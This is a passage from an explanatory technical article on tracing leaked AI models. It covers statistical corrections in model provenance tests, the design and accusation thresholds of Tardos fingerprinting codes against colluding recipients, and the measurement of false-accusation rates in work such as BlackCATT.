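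Vanderplas and colleagues recommend that examiners report how many database entries they searched, how many results came back and how many they examined by hand. A report on a leaked model should likewise give the number of recipients, suspect models and scoring methods it covers, including methods that found nothing.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

Researchers already use these corrections in model provenance testing, which aims to identify the public model another model was built from, usually without a deliberate fingerprint. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses the fact that a fine-tuned model still tends to answer like its parent. The test gives both models the same unfinished sentences of five to twenty words and measures how often their next tokens match.

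Unrelated models agree fairly often. Among the original models in one of their collections, two models gave the same token on 33% of prompts on average, and GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium did so on 64%. So no fixed level of agreement can prove descent. Nikolić and colleagues compare the suspected parent with control models, which are similar in kind but not ancestors of the suspect. They accept the suspected parent as the actual parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does, testing significance with Holm's procedure at the 5% level.

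When there are many possible parents, the test first selects the model that agrees with the suspect most often. If that model is a control, the test ends without naming a parent. Otherwise, the test checks whether that model agrees with the suspect more often than every other candidate and control does.

They tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents they named were correct (precision), and they found the parents of 80–90% of the derived models (recall). In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 176 other checkpoints (saved versions of models) and found 146 of 160 true pairs, with one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs. If one in 2,400 were the true rate and the comparisons were independent, 1,000 comparisons would have a 34% chance of producing at least one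 false match.

Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% on a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied one. If all the controls are general chatbots, a medical model can be mistaken for a derivative of another medical model.

Using more prompts does not solve this problem. On the varied collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Nikolić and colleagues explain that the larger test also detects weaker similarities unrelated to descent. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove these similarities, because they are real. The correction limits how often chance makes one model look closer than another, but the closest model may simply have learned from similar data.

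Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its true descendant. For example, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that, by one measure of output similarity, Llama 2 was further from its descendant CodeLlama than from the independently trained Amber.

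Nikolić and colleagues also tested the easier case in which the investigator names one suspected parent in advance, and precision rose to almost 100%. They point out that a wrong answer then counts as a false positive only if it is the named model. With 57 possible parents and a 5% error rate spread evenly over the 56 wrong ones, the test would name any particular wrong model about 0.09% of the time. The near-perfect precision therefore doesn't indicate the risk of a false accusation when an investigator searches the whole list.

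### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Testing the highest scorer on the same prompts used to pick it can bias the result, because luck helped it come first. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, prove that under certain conditions a very small adjustment is enough. In their example, a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans put Donald Trump first with 276 votes and Ted Cruz second with 214. To check that Trump really led, they calculate how often 490 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly in either direction. The probability is 0.6%, and they need no further correction for the other eleven options in the poll.

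A two-sided test accounts for picking the leader from the data. If Trump and Cruz were tied, either could have come out ahead by chance, so a lead of a given size could occur in two ways. A one-sided test would therefore have to use a limit of 2.5% to give a 5% guarantee. The other candidates require no further correction because the leader has to beat all of them. Hung and Fithian cite a 1982 result by Berger showing that if an investigator draws a conclusion only when every one of several tests succeeds, each test can use the full 5%.

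By this standard, the test that Nikolić and colleagues use is too strict for most comparisons, because Holm's correction tightens their limits when Berger's result makes this unnecessary. The test is too lenient for the largest p-value, usually the runner-up's, which it compares with a one-sided limit of 5% where Hung and Fithian would require 2.5%. If two candidates are exactly tied for first place, the test will declare one of them the winner about 10% of the time.

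Whether all of that 10% is error depends on the claim. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that, with two candidates, an uncorrected one-sided test at 5% can establish that the winner is at least as good as the other. In an exact tie, that claim is true whichever candidate wins. But it is too weak for an accusation, because an innocent recipient may also be at least as similar as anyone else.

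Two easy remedies are to halve the final limit or to choose the candidate on one set of prompts and test it on new ones. Using new prompts is safer because Hung and Fithian's proof covers only particular families of distributions, and agreement counts from shared prompts may not belong to one.

Comparing the winner only with the runner-up can also fail badly if some scores are much noisier than others. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example with five quantities. Four are measured precisely, while the fifth, whose true value is slightly the largest, has a very noisy measurement that can easily land in fourth place. When that happens, the winner beats the runner-up with a p-value of two in a billion, even though its true value is not the largest. In this example, a test that should be wrong at most 5% of the time is wrong at least 34.4% of the time.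 The paper's corrected test also compares the winner with lower-ranked candidates and gives a p-value of 0.42.

Nikolić and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they compare the winner with every other model and use the same number of prompts for each. A developer who could read some recipients' fingerprints from only a few triggers would need to be more careful.

### Provenance sets

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, return a set of possible ancestors instead of a single one. They measure each candidate's distance from the suspect on every prompt and test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. They shuffle the distances among the candidates within each prompt 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled data produce an equally extreme result. If this happens at most 5% of the time, they add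 the closest candidate to the set. They then repeat the test on the rest until the closest remaining candidate fails it.

Given enough prompts, the method's set provably contains every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. This guarantee limits missed detections but not the number of innocent candidates in the set, so a method that always returned the entire list would satisfy it. The guarantee may be useful to an investigator who wants a shortlist for further checks, but it cannot replace a list-wide false-accusation rate.

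The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. This definition excludes the hard cases, in which an unrelated model is closer than the real parent. It also excludes more distant ancestors, since Qiu and colleagues themselves find that similarity decreases with each generation.

The experimental results were better than the proof alone would suggest. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both ancestors in 96% of searches and had 2.1 members on average, so it included an average of at least about 0.1 unrelated models per search. When half the suspects had no parent on the list, the method distinguished them from the other half with precision and recall above 97%.

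Methods that tested each candidate separately did worse as the list grew. Qiu and colleagues report that the recall of one such method, REEF, fell to around 0.1 with 50 candidates. They attribute this to REEF flagging models with no parent on the list, which would mean it correctly cleared only about one in ten of those models. Their own method also lost some accuracy on longer lists when a suspect had at most one ancestor, which they attribute to models from the same family as the true parent.

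### Why ancestry tests cannot tell copies apart

Fingerprinted copies of one model are the extreme case of such a family. Suppose Cedar's copy and another recipient's copy give the same next token on 99.9% of prompts. In a test with 3,000 prompts, they would differ on only about three. Even if the leaked model matched Cedar's copy on all three, that would happen by chance one time in eight. The test of Nikolić and colleagues would identify nobody, whereas a nearest-match rule would identify Cedar.

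Tests that produce far stronger evidence have the same limitation. Zhu and colleagues test whether two models started training from independent random weights. When they compared Llama 2-70B with miqu-1-70b, the leaked model from Mistral, they got a p-value of about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can handle. This shows that the leaked model descends from Llama 2, but it can't identify which of Mistral's customers leaked it, because every customer's copy descends from the same random starting weights.

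If Mistral had tested the leaked file against 1,000 customers' copies in this way, Bonferroni correction would have multiplied each p-value by 1,000, and all of them would still have been negligible. All 1,000 copies would have correctly "matched", because all of them are related to the leaked model. The correction works as intended, but the test only rejects the hypothesis that a copy is independent of the leaked model, so a match doesn't show that the customer leaked it.

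Kuditipudi and colleagues look for traces of the order of a model's training data, which is the same for every copy made after that training. *Stemma* (2026) also looks for behaviour that related models share. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) assigned all 76 derived models in its test to the correct one of six families, but did not try to distinguish models within a family.

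Li and colleagues also try to work out how models within a family are related. They use a third model from the family as a reference point and compare the directions in which the weights have changed. Their method distinguished parent–child pairs from siblings with 82.4% accuracy, averaged over the two types. The siblings were separately fine-tuned models, which normally differ far more than two copies that a developer has made as similar as possible.

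To tell the copies apart, a test has to read the fingerprints, which are the differences the developer put there. An ancestry test can still be a useful first step because, like a mark shared by all copies, it can rule out unrelated suspects. If the test finds that the suspect is related, the developer still has to compare it against N fingerprints and correct for all N comparisons.

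## Accusation thresholds in Tardos codes

So far one recipient has leaked one copy, but two recipients can also work together. If Cedar and Damson compare their copies, every difference they find belongs to a fingerprint, and they can mix the two copies into a third that carries neither codeword. With the eight-bit codewords from the first example, they could produce 00011101, which matches the codewords of Cedar, Damson and Alder in six places each, although Alder is innocent.

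In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a random code for this situation, which later researchers applied to films and music and then to neural networks. The codeword length and the accusation threshold both follow from the list-wide false-accusation rate the developer will tolerate.

### Building the code

The developer starts with the number of recipients N, the tolerated list-wide rate ε, and the largest coalition c it wants to be able to catch. It then follows five steps.

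1. Set the number of positions in each codeword to m = A · c² · ln(N/ε) and the threshold to Z = B · c · ln(N/ε). Tardos used A = 100 and B = 20.
2. For each position, draw a secret bias b between 0 and 1. One way is to pick a random angle between 0° and 90° and square its sine. This favours extreme values: about 41% of biases fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, against 20% for an even spread. The developer leaves out values very close to 0 or 1.
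3. Give each recipient a 1 at that position with probability b, and otherwise a 0.
4. When a suspect model turns up, read its bits and score every recipient at every position by the rule below.
5. Add up each recipient's scores, and accuse everyone whose total exceeds Z.

| | The reading is 1 | The reading is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient has a 1 | +√((1 − b)/b) | −√((1 − b)/b) |
| The recipient has a 0 | −√(b/(1 − b)) | +√(b/(1 − b)) |

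This is the symmetric version of the score, which Laarhoven and de Weger (2011) also use in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*. Tardos's version gave no points where the reading was 0. Simone and Škorić (2011) point out in *Asymptotically false-positive-maximizing attack on non-binary Tardos codes* that this ignored half the information, and the symmetric score made the codes four times shorter.

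This example uses a five-position code, with new codewords for the four companies. Cedar and Damson made the leaked copy together, using Cedar's bit at position 1 and Damson's at position 5. Their bits agree at positions 2, 3 and 4, so they saw nothing to change there. The points for each bit are in brackets.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
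| Bias | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | |
| Reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Alder | 0 (−0.33) | 0 (+0.5) | 1 (+1) | 1 (+0.5) | 1 (−0.33) | 1.33 |
| Birch | 0 (−0.33) | 1 (−2) | 0 (−1) | 1 (+0.5) | 1 (−0.33) | −3.17 |
| Cedar | 1 (+3) | 0 (+0.5) | 1 (+1) | 1 (+0.5) | 1 (−0.33) | **4.67** |
| Damson | 0 (−0.33) | 0 (+0.5) | 1 (+1) | 1 (+0.5) | 0 (+3) | **4.67** |

Counting matches would give Cedar and Damson four each and Alder three, only one match behind. The Tardos score puts Alder more than three points behind. Five positions are far too few for an accusation, because with these biases and this reading, a random innocent recipient would score at least as high as Cedar 6.6% of the time.

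### Why rare symbols count for more

Only about one recipient in ten has a 1 at position 1. If the suspect model's reading there is 1, each of those recipients gains 3 points and every other recipient loses a third of a point. A 1 is common at position 4, so if the reading there is 1, recipients with a 1 gain only half a point, while recipients with a 0 lose 2.

An innocent recipient's score at position 1 has an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. Its variance, here the average squared score, is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1. Simone and Škorić note that no other scoring weights give an average of 0 and a variance of 1 at every bias. An innocent recipient's total over m positions therefore has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √m, whatever the reading and whichever biases the developer drew.

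The extreme biases also hinder a coalition. Three recipients would all agree at a quarter of the positions if their bits came from fair coins, but with Tardos's biases they agree at about 62%. They see no difference between their copies at those positions.

The developer cuts off the ends of the bias range because extreme biases can give a single lucky match too much weight. At a bias of one in a million, one such match would be worth 1,000 points. Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues (2011) warn in *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* that biases arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 generally lead to a high chance of accusing innocent recipients. Tardos set the cutoff at 1/(300c), which is 1/900 for a coalition of three, so no single match can earn more than about 30 points.

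### Why the coalition cannot raise an innocent recipient's score

Innocent recipients are protected because the coalition made its copy without knowing their codewords. Alder's bits were drawn at random, so Alder's expected score at each position is zero, however the coalition mixes its own copies and whatever reading results.

An innocent recipient's total averages zero but can still be large by chance, so the developer needs a limit on how often that happens. Laarhoven and de Weger get one from Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average at most 1/k of the time. They apply it to e^(aS), where S is the innocent recipient's total and a is a small positive number. This quantity grows exponentially with S, so a high total makes it very large. Its average stays modest because it is a product of m separate averages, each only slightly above 1.

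With Tardos's constants, a coalition of three, 1,000 recipients and ε = 0.1%, the code has 12,434 positions and the threshold is 829. For an innocent recipient with total S, the average of e^(aS) is at most e^13.8 when a = 1/30. If S is above 829, e^(aS) is larger than e^27.6. The chance of that is at most e^13.8 / e^27.6 = e^−13.8, or one in a million, which is ε/N.

Each innocent recipient thus has at most an ε/N chance of scoring above the threshold. This is the Bonferroni limit, so the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient on the list is at most N × ε/N = ε.

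The same argument covers a model that comes from no recipient's copy, because its reading doesn't depend on anyone's codeword either. It also covers a damaged copy. Fine-tuning or quantization may scramble Cedar's bits badly, but Birch's average stays at zero unless the scrambling depends on Birch's codeword. With the fixed eight-bit codewords, three damaged bits were enough to incriminate Birch. This protection is the best reason for a developer worried about false accusations to use a Tardos code, even if the developer never expects a coalition.

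The argument fails if the coalition learns other recipients' codewords. Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues list the coalition's ignorance of them as a separate assumption in *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes*. A thief who copied the developer's list of codewords along with the model could construct a reading that implicates Alder. The developer can also weaken the argument by accident, for example by adjusting its triggers to suit particular codewords.

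### Catching a guilty recipient

The guarantee of catching at least one colluder depends on two further conditions. The coalition must have no more than c members, and the marking assumption must hold. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) states the assumption this way: if every colluder has the same bit at some position, the combined copy must have that bit too.

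A single leaker with an undamaged fingerprint gains an average of 2/π points per position, or about 0.64. Simone and Škorić note that, under the marking assumption, a coalition's combined score in the symmetric binary code grows by the same average, however its members choose among their differing bits. Three colluders who share the points equally get about 0.21 each per position, and if they share them unequally, at least one gets more than that. The developer therefore needs a code long enough for an equal share to exceed the threshold.

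If the coalition is larger than planned, every member's share of the score may fall below the threshold, so all of them may escape, but innocent recipients are no worse off. Laarhoven and colleagues give an example of a code for a million recipients and a coalition of up to 25, with 109,585 positions and a threshold of 2,345. The chance of accusing any innocent recipient is at most 0.1%, whatever the coalition's size. The code also catches at least one colluder with 99.9% probability, but only if there are no more than 25.

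The strongest possible guarantee for a code of this kind is that at least one member of the coalition will be identified. The coalition could leak one member's copy unchanged, and nothing in that copy would point to the others.

The marking assumption is plausible for a film, where colluders can cut and paste scenes, but less plausible for a neural network. When colluders average the weights of two copies, the merged model may answer a trigger in a way that neither copy did. *BlackCATT* uses the share of such answers to measure how badly the assumption fails. These failures make missed detections more likely, but they don't weaken the protection of innocent recipients, which doesn't depend on the assumption. Bun and colleagues construct a Tardos-type code that tolerates errors in a small fraction of positions.

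### How long the codewords must be

The required code length grows with the square of the coalition size. Doubling the coalition halves each member's average score at a given length, while the chance variation in an innocent recipient's score grows only with the square root of the length. The developer therefore needs four times as many positions to distinguish coalition members from innocent recipients as reliably as before.

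The number of recipients affects the code length much less because it appears only inside a logarithm. For ε = 0.1%, ln(N/ε) is 9.2 with 10 recipients, 13.8 with 1,000 and 18.4 with 100,000, so the length only doubles when there are ten thousand times as many recipients. The table gives the number of positions for a coalition of three, using four values of the constant A.

| Constant A | Basis for a coalition of three | 10 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 100,000 recipients |
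|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Tardos's original choice | 8,290 | 12,434 | 16,579 |
| 85 | Blayer and Tassa's proof | 7,046 | 10,569 | 14,092 |
| 23.79 | Laarhoven and de Weger's proof | 1,973 | 2,959 | 3,945 |
| 4.93 | Gaussian approximation | 410 | 614 | 819 |

These codewords are long for model fingerprinting. The add-on modules described earlier carried up to 28 bits, and the image decoders carried 48. A developer limited to such short codes can still set a threshold that protects innocent recipients, but probably won't catch three colluders.

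A better binary code would not avoid the problem, because Laarhoven and de Weger cite a lower limit of about 1.39 · c² · ln(N/ε) positions for any binary code against large coalitions.

### Proved constants and the Gaussian approximation

Much of Tardos's constant of 100 came from how he wrote the proof. He linked the two error rates so that missed detections were far rarer than false accusations, the reverse of what most accusers want. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues separated the rates and lowered the constant to about 45 in realistic cases. For large coalitions, they proved a value just above 4π² (about 39.5). All these constants are for the original score, which ignores readings of 0.

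For the symmetric score, Laarhoven and de Weger proved that a constant of 23.79 is enough for any coalition of two or more, if the tolerated rate of missed detections is at least ε/N. They also proved that the constant falls towards π²/2, or about 4.93, as the coalition grows. It falls slowly, and in the example with 25 colluders the proved constant is still 8.46.

Earlier researchers had already reached 4.93 by assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. This is the Gaussian approximation, and it gives the constant in a few lines. An equal share of the coalition's points is (2/π) · m/c, and an innocent recipient's standard deviation is √m. For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding √(2 ln(N/ε)) standard deviations is below ε/N. Setting the share equal to that many standard deviations and solving for m gives

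m = (π²/2) · c² · ln(N/ε).

For a coalition of three, a proof supports a code length of 2,959 positions, while an approximation supports 614. The approximation is appealing because the proofs are cautious. Tardos's threshold of 829, for example, is 7.4 standard deviations above an innocent recipient's average score. If scores were normally distributed, the chance of reaching it would be about one in 19 trillion, but the proof shows only that the chance is at most one in a million.

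A sum of many small random terms is closest to a normal distribution near the middle, but accusation thresholds are far out in the tail. Simone and Škorić explain that the region where the two agree well widens as the code gets longer. In a short code with extreme biases, the threshold can lie well outside that region.

The normal approximation can be far off, as a deliberately extreme example shows. Suppose the reading has a 1 at each of 100 positions, all with a bias of 0.01. An innocent recipient's score has a standard deviation of 10, so the normal approximation puts the one-in-a-million threshold at 47.5. But each match adds almost 10 points and each mismatch subtracts only about 0.1, so six matches give a total of about 50. About one innocent recipient in 1,900 gets six or more matches, which is over 500 times the calculated rate.

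The approximation can also overstate the rate of false accusations. In *Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes* (2010), Simone and Škorić found realistic settings in which the true rate is lower than predicted. The length formula also gives a slightly longer code than necessary, because its logarithm overstates the length a normal distribution requires. In *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (2015), Škorić and Oosterwijk put the difference at 16% for a false-match rate of one in ten million.

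Once a developer has a reading, it can often avoid the approximation. It knows every bias, so it can draw millions of new codewords in the same way as the real ones, score them against the reading and count how many pass the threshold. These codewords belong to no real recipient, so any that pass are false accusations. The method is practical for a false accusation rate of one in a million. For one in a billion it is slow, and the developer would need to calculate the distribution directly.

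### More than two symbols

If a model sorts images into ten classes, it can output any of ten labels for a trigger, so each position of a codeword can hold one of ten symbols. The developer now draws ten biases for each trigger, which add up to 1, and assigns every recipient a label at random according to them. The score depends on the bias b of the label that the suspect model outputs. A recipient with that label gains √((1 − b)/b), and everyone else loses √(b/(1 − b)). For a label with a bias of 0.04, a match adds 4.9 points and a mismatch subtracts 0.2. An innocent recipient's score still has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

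With more symbols, the marking assumption usually becomes stricter. In a binary code, colluders whose bits differ hold both possible symbols, so the merged model may give either one. With ten labels, the usual version requires the merged model to give one of the labels assigned to a colluder, even where those labels differ.

The coalition can also partly control its total. Simone and Škorić work out which of its symbols the coalition should use at each position to make that total as low as possible, and they say that this attack maximises false accusations in long codes. This is true if the developer lowers the threshold to keep catching colluders. If the developer instead sets the threshold to keep false matches below a fixed limit, the attack causes missed detections.

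### A threshold that moves with the number of triggers

Each query to a suspect model may cost money or alert its owner, so a developer would like to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *BlackCATT* uses a threshold that depends on t, the number of triggers asked so far. If p is the tolerated false-match rate and τ is the smallest bias allowed, the threshold is

Z(t) = L/(3√τ) + √(L²/(9τ) + 2Lt), where L = ln(1/p).

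The printed formula has a plus-or-minus sign, and the version here uses the only choice that gives a positive threshold. It follows from Bernstein's inequality, which Škorić and Oosterwijk use in place of Markov's. Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability that a sum of independent terms falls far from its average, given the variance of the terms and the largest value any term can take. It does not use the Gaussian approximation. The terms with τ raise the threshold to allow for a few chance matches on rare labels, and 2Lt allows for ordinary chance variation over t triggers.

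The guarantee given by p covers one recipient and one check, made after a number of triggers that the developer chose in advance. It does not cover the whole list, or a run in which the developer checks the score after every trigger. In Škorić and Oosterwijk's notation, the list-wide rate depends on the number of recipients multiplied by ε₁, so ε₁ is the limit for one innocent recipient. Škorić and colleagues explicitly define the same symbol as the chance of accusing one specific innocent user. The number of triggers must be set in advance because Bernstein's inequality applies to a sum with a fixed number of terms.

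*BlackCATT* uses 250 triggers and a false-accusation limit of one in a million, with τ = 0.01 for ten labels and 0.001 for a hundred. The table shows the threshold after 250 triggers when the same limit has to cover more cases.

| What the limit covers | Limit per comparison | Threshold, ten labels | Threshold, a hundred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recipient, one check | 1 in a million | 141 | 313 |
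| 1,000 recipients, one check | 1 in a billion | 192 | 459 |
| 1,000 recipients, a check after every trigger | 4 in a trillion | 232 | 576 |

With ten labels, correcting for 1,000 recipients raises the threshold from 141 to 192. If the developer kept it at 141, the list-wide false-accusation rate could be as high as 0.1%. The Gaussian approximation gives thresholds of only 75 and 95, so the guarantee roughly doubles the score needed for an accusation.

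The correction requires some extra queries from the developer. If every answer from a leaked copy matched its recipient's codeword and earned 3 points, the recipient would pass the uncorrected threshold after 34 triggers and the corrected one after 51.

If the developer holds the threshold at 192 from the first trigger to the last, it can check as often as it likes and doesn't need to divide the limit among 250 checks, as in the last row of the table. By Doob's inequality, the same bound then applies to the highest total reached at any point in the run. However, a guilty recipient's total has to reach 192 even early in the run, when the moving threshold would have been lower. In the 3-point example, that takes 65 triggers instead of 51.

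Laarhoven and colleagues studied a similar problem in live broadcasts, where the distributor disconnects colluders while the programme is still running. Accusing during the broadcast required only slightly larger constants than accusing at the end. *Optimal sequential fingerprinting* (Laarhoven, 2015) compares that scheme with one based on Abraham Wald's sequential test, which was designed for evidence that arrives piece by piece. Both schemes approach the shortest possible code length for large coalitions, and Laarhoven generally prefers the one based on Wald's test.

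## Whether calculated false-match rates hold on real models

To keep the chance of any false accusation among 1,000 recipients at one in a million, a developer needs a false-match rate of one in a billion per comparison. Nobody has measured such a rate by counting false matches. Developers calculate it from assumptions, chiefly that the codewords are random and that an innocent recipient's codeword does not affect what the developer reads from the suspect model. If an assumption is wrong, the true rate can be many times higher. Fernandez and colleagues, for instance, had to correct the bits they read from images because unmarked images did not produce 0s and 1s like fair coin tosses.

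### What a test with no false matches can show

If a developer makes n independent comparisons and finds no false match, they can say with 95% confidence that the true false-match rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no false match is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A test of 250 models with no false match therefore puts the rate below about 1.2%, which is far too high a bound to confirm a calculated rate of one in a billion.

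The table shows how large a clean test has to be. The last column is for a developer who checks each unrelated model against the whole list and records only whether anyone was accused.

| List-wide limit | Recipients | Single-comparison limit | Independent comparisons needed | Unrelated models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 |
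| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion | 3 million |

A developer can test a 1% limit by checking 300 unrelated models against the whole list at once, since it can collect or train that many. This approach doesn't help much with a limit of one in a million. The result also applies only to models like those tested, and only to wrong-model errors.

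Published tests are smaller than this. *BlackCATT* used 250 unrelated models. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, used 14, and Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *CLMTracing*, used three. Even with no false matches, tests of those sizes could only put the true rate below 1.2%, 19% and 63%. (For very small tests 3/n is too high, so the last two figures come from the exact formula.)

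### Simulating rare matches

Watermarking researchers faced the problem of measuring very low false-alarm rates long before anyone marked model weights. *Experimental Assessment of the Reliability for Watermarking and Fingerprinting Schemes* (Cérou, Furon and Guyader, 2008) gives the example of home video recorders that refuse to copy marked films. Manufacturers would tolerate one false alarm in 400 hours, which is about one in 100,000 decisions if the recorder makes one every ten seconds. Testing that rate accurately would take 40,000 hours of unmarked video, more than four years.

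Their alternative, rare-event simulation, breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely ones. For a codeword of random symbols, it could work like this:

1. Draw 1,000 random codewords in the same way as the real ones, and score each against the reading from the suspect model.
2. Keep the 500 with the highest scores, and note the lowest score among them. A random codeword has about a one-in-two chance of reaching it.
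3. Copy the survivors to get back to 1,000, then redraw a few symbols in each copy. If this takes a copy below the noted score, undo the change.
4. Repeat with a higher cutoff each time, until the cutoff reaches the accusation threshold.

Each round halves the probability, so 30 rounds reach one in a billion. That takes about 30,000 scores. By the paper's formula, the estimate would have a standard error of about 17% of its value. Simple counting would need about 33 billion scores to be as accurate. The method tends to overestimate slightly, which is safer for an innocent recipient. *Estimating the Probability of False Alarm for a Zero-Bit Watermarking Technique* (Furon, Jégourel and colleagues, 2009) checked the method in a case where a formula gives the exact probability.

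*Estimating the minimal length of Tardos code* (Furon, Pérez-Freire and colleagues, 2009) used simulation to estimate how often a Tardos code would incriminate an innocent person, and concluded that the codes can be far shorter than the proofs require. But it simulated the coalition as well as the codewords, and assumed that the coalition follows the same strategy at every position and that any later damage flips symbols at random, at a rate the coalition doesn't control. The proofs behind *BlackCATT*'s moving threshold, in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*, likewise assume that a coalition's strongest strategy is the same at every position. Such uniformity is more plausible for a compressed film than for a neural network, which may stop responding to some triggers but not others.

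Rare-event simulation can estimate a false-match rate without billions of comparisons against random codewords, but it can't replace tests on real models. The simulation needs a way to generate new examples from the right population. A developer can generate new codewords because it knows how it drew the originals, but it has no comparable method for slightly altering one unrelated model to get another that is just as typical. The simulation also assumes that the real recipients' codewords are no different from freshly drawn ones, which may not be true in *BlackCATT*.

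### Triggers that depend on the codewords

*BlackCATT* marks image classifiers that 20 to 60 data owners train together. A central server sends each owner its own copy. All the copies share the same triggers, which start as random noise. After each round of training, the server adjusts the triggers' pixels so that each copy can more easily produce the labels assigned to it.

These adjustments could undermine the main protection of a Tardos code, because the reading might no longer be independent of an innocent recipient's codeword. Suppose that many recipients have the label "maple tree" for one trigger. The adjustments may give the noise some features of a maple tree, and an unrelated classifier trained on the same categories might then output "maple tree" too. Its output would depend on the recipients' labels even though it never carried a fingerprint.

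One such trigger does little harm, particularly since a common label earns few points. The researchers point out that a false accusation would require a recipient's labels to match these tendencies. But a small bias adds up, so using more triggers would make the problem worse. If the bias gave an innocent recipient an extra 0.1 points per trigger on average, it would add 25 points after 250 triggers and 100 points after 1,000. The standard deviation of the score from chance alone is only 16 points after 250 triggers and 32 points after 1,000.

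### BlackCATT's test of false accusations

At the paper's usual limit of one in a million, the main experiments produced no false accusations, so the researchers raised the limit to 10% to make errors frequent enough to count. To test for wrong-recipient errors, they merged the copies of randomly chosen coalitions and recorded how often the system accused someone outside the coalition.

| Recipients | One leaker | Two colluders | Five colluders |
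|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

When several recipients passed the threshold at the same time, the researchers counted only the one with the highest score, so these rates do not show how often innocent recipients reach it. A single leaker with an intact fingerprint gains points so quickly that the accusation usually comes before an innocent recipient has had much opportunity to reach the threshold by chance. Five colluders share the points, which leaves more time for a false accusation. The zero rates for single leakers also come from few distinct cases, because a training run with 60 recipients produces only 60 final copies.

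For wrong-model errors, they trained 250 unmarked classifiers and checked each against a list of 60 recipients. The classifiers had the same design and training data as the marked ones, so that any shared tendencies would be most likely to appear. The system falsely accused at least one recipient for 21 of the 250 models (8.4%). Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 13%.

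The researchers don't expect the triggers to be fully independent of the labels, but they say independence is a reasonable approximation for the numbers of recipients they tested, because 8.4% is close to the permitted 10%.

That comparison is misleading if the 10% is a limit for each recipient, as it is in Tardos-code theory. The paper's phrase "any data-owner" is ambiguous on this point. With a 10% chance of a false match for each of the 60 recipients, 99.8% of the unrelated models would have led to an accusation.

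On this reading, the measured rate is nearly 70 times lower than the guaranteed limit, because by the growth formula a list-wide rate of 8.4% corresponds to about 0.15% per recipient. That per-recipient rate would give a list-wide rate of 2.9% with 20 recipients and 58% with 600. So the result does not mean that a 10% setting will keep the list-wide rate of false accusations below 10% on a longer list.

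The paper's conclusion may still be right, but for a different reason. The threshold comes from a cautious bound, so independent triggers should produce far fewer false matches than the bound allows. A rough calculation from the paper's settings, assuming independence, gives a list-wide false-match rate of around 10% for 60 recipients. The measured rate of 8.4% is close to that, so there is no sign that the adjusted triggers raised it by much.

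This is evidence only about the relaxed threshold. After 250 triggers with a hundred possible labels, a recipient is accused at 66 points if the limit on false accusations is 10%, but at 313 if it is the usual one in a million. A dependence that makes little difference to an innocent recipient's chance of reaching 66 points could still multiply the much smaller chance of reaching 313.

The average score would be a more sensitive test. Scoring the 250 models against the 60 recipients gives 15,000 scores, which should average zero if the labels and triggers are independent. The developer could also score the same models against thousands of freshly drawn codewords. If the real recipients' codewords scored consistently higher than the fresh ones, the triggers would depend in some way on the real codewords, and any simulation with fresh codewords would give the wrong false-match rate.

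### False accusations after pruning and retraining

A footnote in *BlackCATT* reports a case in which the protection failed. The case involves κ, a setting of the Tardos code that controls how unequal the label probabilities are. The main experiments used κ = 0.5, which makes some labels much rarer than others. Setting κ = 100 makes all the labels almost equally likely, which earlier work had found better for catching coalitions whose merged model tends to give the majority's label.

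With κ = 100, the researchers found "non-negligible false accusations against specific users in certain cases". These occurred particularly with VGG16, one of the two classifier designs tested, when a coalition's merged model had been heavily pruned and then retrained. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. The researchers think pruning removed most of the fingerprint, while retraining restored the model's normal tendencies in classifying images.

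If so, the model's answers to the triggers would depend on what the triggers happen to resemble. Recipients whose labels fit those answers would gain points each time, which would explain why the errors fell on specific recipients instead of spreading across the list, as they would if the damage were random.

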